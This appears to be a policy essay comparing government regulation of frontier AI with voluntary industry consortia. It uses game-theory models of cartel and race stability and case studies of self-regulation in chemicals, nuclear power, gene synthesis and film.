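The most practical objection to a regulator is that government is short of experts. The Los Angeles Times article on nuclear power warns that review by people who do not know what to look for "can be worse than nothing", and City Journal, a conservative magazine, considers self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures. Third Way puts the federal testing centre's budget at $15 million, above the Associated Press's figure, and still thinks it far too small. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. An industry body would also have to learn, although it could pay its staff better. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem by making developers pay outside experts to act as verifiers, but the Commerce Department would still need enough skilled people to recognise a bad one.

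Laws can also arrive late. Doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times. Once passed, a law can go out of date. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, also likes this approach because verifiers could change their tests without waiting for Congress.

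An important weakness of the bill is that it lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If they cut the amount needed by two-thirds, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and would no longer be covered, although it would be just as dangerous. Beier and MacCarthy call thresholds based purely on computing power arbitrary. Google's idea of testing what models can do would avoid the problem, but a regulator would first have to know which models to test.

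David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, expects an agency to be slow in its daily work as well. He called Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Beier and MacCarthy would treat an audit as approved if the government did not act on it within a set time, as happens with large mergers. This would keep the queue moving, but an understaffed agency would approve some dangerous models by running out of time.

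Aidan Gomez's worry that large companies will use safety rules against smaller ones applies to laws too, and the Los Angeles Times argues that AI companies welcome only regulation they have designed. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds partly address this worry. A start-up that had spent $200 million on AI over three years would not need an annual audit, because that duty begins at $1 billion. A public agency also has to publish its proposed rules and let competitors comment on them, which a private consortium does not have to do. The worry is therefore a reason to design the agency carefully, but a weak argument for letting the same companies write the rules in private.

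A national law is harder to enforce against developers abroad. Sacks's other complaint was that China would not adopt the same constraints, so regulation would handicap American companies. But a country can at least bind foreign companies that sell to its people. The EU's legal duties apply to American developers in Europe, including Meta, which declined to sign the voluntary Code of Practice. America could likewise bind Chinese developers that want American customers.

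But a country's fines are little threat to a developer that never sells there, and an American law could not make a laboratory in Beijing train its models more slowly. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on Cold War arms-control agreements. American developers could not negotiate such a treaty themselves, even if they all joined a consortium.

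## Why firms stay out, and how many must join: a worked model

A treaty has the same basic weakness as a consortium, because nobody can force a country to sign it. Economists have studied for decades how large a voluntary group can grow before its members do better by leaving, first in price-fixing cartels and later in environmental agreements. The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many companies could refuse to join an AI consortium before it failed.

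### When a group holds together

The cartel model comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). Members of the cartel produce less to raise the price. Firms outside it sell at the same high price and produce as much as they like, so they always earn more than the members. A member may still do better by staying if the industry has only a few firms, because its departure would noticeably weaken the cartel and lower the price. It stays if the lower price would cost it more than it would gain from producing freely.

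A group is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no non-member would gain by joining. Write M(k) for what each member earns when there are k members, and N(k) for what each non-member earns. The two conditions are then

N(k − 1) ≤ M(k) (no member gains by leaving)

M(k + 1) ≤ N(k) (no non-member gains by joining)

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite and their costs are the same. The proof lets firms join one at a time for as long as the next one gains by it. In their numerical example the process stops at three members, however many more firms the industry has. Suppose there are six firms and each would earn 100 without a cartel. In a cartel of three, each member earns 106.7 and would earn 105.8 if it left. Each outsider earns 113.8 and would earn 112.5 if it joined. Nobody wants to move, although the outsiders are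 doing best.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked a similar question about treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. Pollution treaties help the public, unlike cartels, but the incentives are alike because members restrain themselves and outsiders share the benefit. Barrett found that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. A voluntary agreement in frontier AI is more promising in this respect because there are few developers, so each one's departure matters more.

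### Six equal developers

In an example with invented numbers, six equal AI developers are considering a rule that requires several months of outside testing before a release. Each developer that adopts the rule loses 5, but its adoption gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 2, because there are fewer accidents and the public trusts AI more. If k developers adopt the rule, each member gets 2k − 5 and each non-member gets 2k.

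| Members | Each member gets | Each non-member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | – |

Three is the smallest number of developers that can gain by adopting the rule together. If all six adopted it, each would get 7, compared with 0 if none did. But a developer that joins gives up 5 and gets back only 2, so if three had already joined, joining would reduce a fourth developer's payoff from 6 to 3.

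If one of the three members left, the remaining two would lose 1 each by keeping the rule, so they would drop it. The developer that left would then get 0 instead of 1. It would gain 3 by leaving only if the other two kept the rule. In a group of four, a member leaves because it knows the other three will keep the rule, and its payoff rises from 3 to 6. Three is therefore the only group size at which the rule operates and no developer gains by joining or leaving.

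A more valuable rule can attract fewer members. If each adoption gave everyone a benefit of 4 instead of 2, two developers who adopted the rule would already gain 3 each, and a third would lose 1 by joining them. The stable group would shrink to two, even though the six would gain 19 each if they all adopted it. In models of environmental treaties, too, large agreements are often least likely where cooperation would be worth the most.

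### When non-members take business

In that example, a non-member enjoys the members' restraint but does them no harm. In practice developers fear that customers will move to a rival that releases its models sooner. So let each member also lose 1 unit of business to each non-member. With k members there are 6 − k non-members, and a member gets

2k − 5 − (6 − k) = 3k − 11

A non-member gets the shared benefit of 2k and wins 1 unit from each of the k members, which makes 3k.

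| Members | Shared benefit | Cost of the rule | Business lost to non-members | Each member gets | Each non-member gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 7 | – |

Three members now lose 2 each, so the scheme needs four. It can survive two refusals, but a third ends it.

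Once the rule is in operation, joining always costs a non-member 8. The developer pays 5 for the rule and gets 2 back. It also gives up the 1 it was taking in business from each member and starts losing 1 to each remaining non-member. With five other developers, these losses always total 5, so the full cost is 5 − 2 + 5 = 8.

The fourth developer to join is an exception because the rule would not operate without it, so it gets 1 by joining instead of 0. But each developer would rather be one of the two left outside with 12. All six may therefore wait for others to join first, and the rule may never start even though any four would gain from it. A developer whose chief executive has publicly called for the rule, as Amodei has, is in a poor position to wait.

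### Making membership worth more than 8

To bring in the fifth and sixth developers, a consortium needs a members-only benefit, a penalty for staying out, or a combination of the two worth more than 8, such as a benefit of 5 and a penalty of 4. Reimbursing the testing cost of 5 would not be enough, because developers would still lose business. Early warnings about attacks on models are probably not worth enough either. Some older industries had benefits or penalties large enough to keep most firms in.

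The members could also pay the last developer to join. Its arrival would raise each of the other five from 4 to 7, a total gain of 15, so they could pay it 9 and still be better off. But if developers expect the last one to get a payment, each has a reason to be last. A payment from five competitors to a sixth for slowing down would also raise antitrust concerns.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, suggests a different members-only benefit. A voluntary body would arrange deals in which developers share computing power, data and some research findings. It would charge a fee for each deal, spend the money on safety research, and exclude any developer that bypassed it. Developers would use it if the fee was smaller than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging one themselves. Sharing computing power could speed up the race. The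 fee is meant to offset this, but Kapelko concedes that the body could do net harm if too much of the "safety" research also made models more capable.

### Minimum participation clauses

Under a minimum participation clause, a rule takes effect only when enough firms have signed. In the example with lost business, the clause would set the minimum at four. A developer could then sign first without fear of becoming one of three members that lose 2 each, because the rule would not take effect with fewer than four.

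The clause makes it safe to go first, but it does nothing to attract a fifth developer, whose payoff would still fall from 12 to 4 if it joined. A clause requiring all six signatures would get them only if developers believed it, because each would then be choosing between 7 and nothing. But if five signed and the sixth refused, the five would get 4 each by going ahead anyway and nothing by keeping to the clause. A developer that expected them to go ahead would refuse and collect 15. A clause requiring five has the same problem, because four members still gain without the fifth. The threat to give up is believable only when the clause requires four, since three members would lose by going ahead.

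A clause that requires everyone to join before the rules take effect also gives a veto to a company whose head objects to joint rules on principle, as Zuckerberg does. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it still has not. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed only 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the treaty could not start without Russia, which bargained before ratifying it in 2004. The clause helped to bring in Russia, but the United States never joined.

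Some rules need no minimum number of members. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that each laboratory begin by publishing who can stop a release and who answers for approving one. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees and the automatic halts that stock exchanges use, and found that nearly all began with one party acting without waiting for the rest. In the worked example, a developer would adopt a rule on its own if the rule cost it less than the 2 it gets back and lost it no customers. But few rules with such a low cost will slow anyone down, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say theirs does not ask companies to slow down.

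### Unequal firms and hidden cheating

Joining would cost some real developers less than others. A developer that already does the testing the rule requires would pay nothing extra for it, so joining costs that developer 3 instead of 8.

Which companies refuse can matter more than how many. Suppose one large developer stays out and takes 3 units of business from each member instead of 1. The other five companies would gain 2 units each if they all joined. If one of them also refused, the remaining four would lose 1 unit each and the scheme would fail. If the large developer took 6 units from each member, its refusal alone would end the scheme. A consortium that signed up twenty small companies but not that developer would achieve little.

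Firms that are behind may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race. Unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Players who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it suggests that the developers whose membership matters most for safety may not be the leaders.

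A member can also cheat by staying in the consortium and secretly ignoring the rule. It then saves the same 8 as a non-member and keeps the members-only benefit. If the consortium catches and expels half of its cheats, the benefit must be worth more than 16 to deter cheating, because a cheat has only an even chance of losing it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) found in a model of an AI race that voluntary pledges led to good results when someone punished companies that broke them. That supports a consortium with inspectors, though only companies that have made a pledge can be punished this way.

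Repeated dealings make cheating and leaving less attractive. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and all six developers have joined. A developer that leaves gets 15 in the first year and, if the others respond by dropping the rule, nothing after that. If it stays, it gets 7 a year, or 21 over three years, so a patient developer would stay.

However, carrying out the threat would hurt the other five, who could get 4 each by keeping the rule. The developer that left might reasonably expect them not to follow through. One of Barrett's two models deals with this by allowing only threats that members would not later agree to drop, and in that model large groups still achieved little.

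### A race with one prize

Threats about future years work only if those years will resemble the present. Many people at AI companies believe that the first developer to reach a certain level of capability will gain so much that later rounds will hardly matter.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between the teams.

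Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can narrowly overtake it by choosing s − d. The follower will do so if s − d, its expected payoff from winning, is greater than s(1 − e), its expected payoff from letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below d/e. With a lead d of 0.2 and an enmity e of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, e is 1, the limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous.

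Kapelko describes a 2025 model by Tan in which the risk of disaster gives neither company a good reason to stop racing. A disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally, so it makes no difference when a company compares leading with following. Companies can then keep racing even when the race has a negative expected value for them.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield considered how developers could escape the prisoner's dilemma. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, have a lot to gain if everyone cooperates and have a lot to lose if nobody does. It also helps if a company that cooperates alone loses little and one that exploits the others' restraint gains little. In the worked example, a minimum participation clause protects the cooperators, and a penalty for staying out reduces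 what a non-member can gain.

A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), tries to estimate how much one company's restraint would achieve. It models three laboratories during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, each puts half of its computing power into making models more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that is best for the three laboratories, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

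If only one of the three laboratories adopts that slow pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is worth having, and is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But few boards would agree to slow down alone, because by the model's formula the laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize would drop from a third to about 1%.

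Gan also considers rules like the White House accord, which cover safety but don't limit speed. If every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing laboratories would respond by putting 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to about 54%. So a safety rule that doesn't limit the race can lose some of its effect even if every laboratory joins.

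The paper also finds that if every laboratory published its research findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Actual releases are far from this, because they come late and leave a lot out. All these figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75% starting risk, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still helps, reducing the risk to about 4%, but there is less risk to remove.

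Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about voluntary restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Let λ be the danger from racing, g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Whether the two firms can restrain themselves without a government depends on λ.

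| Danger from racing | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research moving at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example, with λ at 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, and 0.345 if it races too. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. If the leader expected its rival to slow down as well, both would do better by slowing down. So between the two limits, the outcome can depend on what companies expect of one another.

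Firms in this model can maintain restraint by threatening to race again if either one speeds up. The threat is weaker when unreleased models are hidden, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes would help the rival notice sooner. Armstrong and his co-authors, however, found that more information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its precautions. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also respond by slowing down together.

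The hopeful result may not hold for six developers. With two firms, a return to racing harms only one firm that kept its word, but with six it harms five, and those five may prefer not to punish the cheat.

### Who joins a lax scheme

These models assume that every member follows the rule. In the example with lost business, if four developers join but one only pretends to adopt the rule, the three honest members get −2 each, the same as if the fourth had never signed. The consortium may look successful to the public while its most careful members consider leaving.

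Adverse selection makes such members likely if nobody checks. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash that compared four environmental programmes run by trade associations, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in industries such as chemicals, textiles and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting firms were more likely to join, while in another the cleaner firms were. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

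Lenox offers expulsion as a likely explanation, though four programmes are too few to prove that it made the difference. This is plausible because a polluting firm has little reason to join a programme that will inspect it and then publicly expel it. But expulsion is harder for an AI consortium than for a large trade association. If the scheme needs four members and has only four, it cannot expel one without ending the rule. It needs a spare member before it can credibly threaten expulsion, which is another reason to recruit more developers than the minimum.

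Lenox also found that large firms heavily involved in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, tended to support their industry's programme even though other firms took advantage of it. The programme would probably have collapsed without their support. This fits the theory that a firm stays when its departure would end the scheme, though these firms also had the most to gain from the industry's good reputation.

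Lenox calls companies that behave well without joining "loners". They may have their own way of managing safety, or may not want to share a label with careless members. Zuckerberg describes Meta in much this way. Customers and governments cannot easily tell a loner from a free rider from a membership list, so a careful company outside the consortium would still need to let someone inspect its work.

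## What made non-members comply, or not, in four other industries

Companies in four older industries have also had to choose between joining a voluntary body and staying outside it. Chemical makers lost little by staying out, and companies that make DNA to order could save money by doing so. Nuclear operators that stayed out risked losing their insurance, and film producers risked losing access to the best cinemas. The cases differ too in how much of the industry joined, how easy it was to catch cheats, and what the government could do if the scheme failed.

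### Chemicals: codes that nobody checked

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of every chemical company, including the careful ones. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

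By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made more than half of the industry's output. The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

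A company outside the association could sell the same chemicals to the same customers. The codes called for members to check how their suppliers and customers handled chemicals. This might have led members to shut out careless companies, but the remedy for a careless supplier was to offer it training.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used a public register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those typical of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. This kept a large pesticide factory from looking worse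 than a small soap factory just because of its size or products.

Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than companies of similar size in the same branch of the industry. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After Responsible Care began, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, it affected non-members more than members. The register probably helped, because every large plant had to publish its emissions whether or not its owner had joined.

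The finding that members were slower is less certain than the finding that they were not faster. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That adjustment relies on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did.

It is also hard to tell how membership affects pollution, because companies that find it hard to cut pollution may be especially keen to join, and they would then improve slowly whatever the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if new local rules forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the codes would cost Dow less to follow, so it would be more likely to join. If it did, its Louisiana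 plant would become a member's plant too, but the New Jersey rules would not directly change that plant's emissions. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme gives a better idea of how membership affects pollution.

The results, published in 2013, were worse for Responsible Care than those of King and Lenox. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. A company might let its emissions rise if the Responsible Care name protected it from complaints. The method depends on the assumption that companies don't learn from cleaning up one plant how to clean up their others, which may not be entirely true.

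The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, matching members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, suggested that membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even at the lower figure, membership would save about $180 million a year. The difference between accidents and pollution would make sense if members mostly used advice that helped them, because an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions.

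The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care had begun. Companies could therefore benefit from the scheme even if the air around their plants was no cleaner.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that successful schemes often have outsiders check on members and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline them. The association brought in outside auditors, and from 2005 its members had to be certified. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996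 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its risks but set no limit on what it could emit. Google's "procedural" audits of AI developers would have the same weakness. The American Chemistry Council reports better results in *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026*, with more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious category of process accidents since 2017. But these figures cover only members, and non-members may have improved just as much.

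### Nuclear power: peer inspectors, an insurer and a regulator

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying strict federal rules. Two months later, in December, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

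The main history of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title comes from a utility executive, who said each company with a nuclear licence was a hostage of all the others. Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012) explains why. Electricity can come from coal, gas or water, so the public could do without nuclear power if there were another accident at a badly run plant. Careful utilities therefore had a financial reason to worry about careless ones elsewhere. Governments also regulated what the plants' owners could earn, which limited the profit from taking risks.

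INPO's inspections are much more demanding than Responsible Care's self-assessments were. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered whether oil companies should copy INPO's inspections. According to its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report.

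Employees of other plants know where a tired crew is likely to cut corners, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO also matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, and members split the cost according to how many reactors each owned.

INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which means problems serious enough to shut the plant. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. At dinner, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a 1. One former nuclear executive compared that grade to an Academy Award. When the commission wrote, about 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4.

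Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities have a financial reason to earn good grades and stay in INPO. The plants insure their sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns. Its staff read the grades at INPO, and it charges lower premiums for the best plants. A utility that left INPO would have to tell the insurer and show how it would replace INPO's oversight, and the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling its cover. No utility had ever tried to leave. Federal rules require operators to carry insurance for cleaning up their sites after an accident, so a utility cannot go without cover. The insurer therefore has power over any company that wants to run a reactor.

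The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, can step in when INPO's pressure fails. INPO keeps its grades from the public but tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant. INPO's most famous case began in December 1984, when inspectors reported widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some workers were sleeping on the job. Over the next two years, INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters but got no satisfactory response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

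At Peach Bottom, inspectors from INPO identified the problem and INPO's criticism helped remove the managers, but only a government order stopped the reactor. King and Lenox, comparing INPO with Responsible Care, quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The industry's record has improved since 1979. In the early 1970s American reactors produced less than half the electricity they could have made by running at full power all year, and by 2010 they produced about 91%. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer, and no American plant has had another accident like Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Plants that run reliably also make more money, so the improvements INPO asked for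 often paid for themselves.

Critics have worried that the regulator relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that INPO and NRC inspections had not caught in time. The plant's operator belonged to FirstEnergy, the company whose overgrown trees helped cause the blackout a year later.

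The oil spill commission thought oil companies should set up a similar body outside their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could easily meet. INPO, by contrast, had kept its inspectors apart from the industry's lobbyists.

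### Gene synthesis: most of the market, but no law behind it

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from companies. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but a few could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Many companies therefore screen orders by checking both the requested sequence and the customer before shipping.

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on how to screen orders. Members promise to screen every gene they are asked to make, check who the customer is, and keep records for at least eight years. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes, but the industry has no public register against which to check this.

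The members could easily have agreed on a weaker rule. In 2009 a smaller group of mostly German companies was already drafting a code that required an expert to examine every suspicious order. Two larger competitors proposed a cheaper, automated method. After critics objected publicly, the two companies dropped the proposal, and the consortium they helped found also required expert review. Some large customers preferred suppliers with a reputation for being careful, which probably made this decision easier.

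Screening still puts a company at a disadvantage to competitors that don't screen, and the disadvantage can grow as DNA gets cheaper. Suppose a company fills 100,000 orders a year at $100 each, and 2% of them need an hour of an expert's time at $60 an hour. The reviews cost $120,000, or 1.2% of its $10 million revenue. If competition cuts the price of an order to $25, the same reviews cost 4.8% of revenue. Better software can reduce the number of orders that need a review. The company also loses customers who would rather not wait or answer questions.

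For most of the consortium's history, a non-member in the United States has been free not to screen. Laws on exports and on the most dangerous organisms apply to every company, but the government's guidance on screening, issued in 2010 and updated in 2023, was voluntary. Some non-members screen anyway, but customers cannot tell which ones do, because the DNA they receive is the same either way. The consortium can expel a member that stops screening, but the company would keep its machines and most of its customers.

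Partial membership also protects the public less than the 80% figure suggests. Screening is meant to stop a few very harmful orders among a huge number of harmless ones, so one careless supplier can matter a great deal. The same is true of testing AI models before release.

The American government tried to change this through its spending. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to write a screening framework, which they published in April 2024. Scientists with federal research grants would be allowed to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed it. American universities depend heavily on those grants, so non-members that sold to them would have had to screen or lose many of their customers. The rule was due to take effect in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised or new framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

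Lawmakers have also proposed binding rules. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. Early in 2026, the American senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require screening. These proposals came more than sixteen years after the consortium began. The companies had made a law easier to write by showing that screening was practical and affordable, but a law binding non-members did not quickly follow.

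Such attacks are so rare that it is impossible to know whether screening has prevented one. The consortium's clearest achievement is keeping many large, competing companies paying for a precaution that no law required. Members could see that a single attack using DNA from one of them might destroy the business, much as nuclear utilities saw a similar risk to theirs after Three Mile Island.

### Film: a seal that opened the cinemas

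Hollywood's Production Code had a very different purpose, but it is the clearest example of a private rule that non-members obeyed. The studios' trade association adopted it in 1930 to control how films treated sex, crime and religion. The studios often ignored it for the first four years. Then Catholic leaders organised the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid indecent films, and the studios feared both a boycott and federal censorship.

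In 1934 the association set up an office under Joseph Breen to approve scripts and finished films. An approved film received a seal, and the association's members agreed not to distribute or show a film without one. A company that broke the agreement faced a $25,000 fine.

The seal mattered because the biggest studios also owned cinemas. Five of them had interests in only about 17% of American cinemas, but including at least 70% of those that showed new films first in cities of more than 100,000 people. A film usually made much of its money in these first-run cinemas, and success there helped sell it elsewhere. An independent producer who had never joined the association would therefore send his script to Breen and cut whatever Breen disliked.

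Cheating was easy to detect, since anybody with a ticket could see what was in a film. Producers also needed Breen's approval before a film opened, so the office didn't have to find offenders afterwards. The system was strong, but a film could still succeed without a seal. Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw* lost its seal in 1946 because of its advertising, and still sold a great many tickets at cinemas willing to show it.

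In 1948 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, a case about the studios' use of their control of cinemas against competitors, not about the Code. The decision led the five studios to sell their cinemas over the following decade. The new owners wanted films that would fill seats and had less reason to protect the studios' agreement. In 1952 the court ruled that the constitution's protection of free speech covered films. This made government censorship less likely, which weakened one of the threats that had made the studios strict in 1934.

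The director Otto Preminger tested the Code in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy whose characters talk lightly about seduction and virginity. Breen's office refused it a seal. United Artists, which had no chain of cinemas to protect, released the film anyway. The Legion of Decency condemned it and several states banned it, but enough cinemas showed it that it earned more than $3 million. In 1955, Preminger and United Artists released another film without a seal, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about heroin addiction. The association relaxed the Code the next year and replaced it with age ratings in 1968.

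The loss of the cinemas explains at most part of the decline. Television was also taking the studios' audience, foreign films were showing Americans what Hollywood left out, and public attitudes to sex were changing. But the order of events fits the idea that outsiders had obeyed because the studios owned the cinemas. Producers without a seal had trouble reaching the public until the studios began selling their cinemas. Preminger was then able to reach it without a seal, and other producers learned from his success.

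Giving private bodies this much power is also risky, because gatekeepers can make bad rules effective. The Code forbade films to show romance between black and white characters, and cinemas enforced that rule along with the others.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the four schemes. The chemicals entries mostly describe the years before outside certification, and the film entries describe 1934 to 1948 unless they give a later date.

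| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Gene synthesis | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of industry inside | More than half of output | Every operator | About 80% of capacity, by the consortium's estimate | All the major studios |
| Cost of staying out | Low | Probable loss of insurance | Low, and non-members can save the cost of screening | Loss of the best cinemas |
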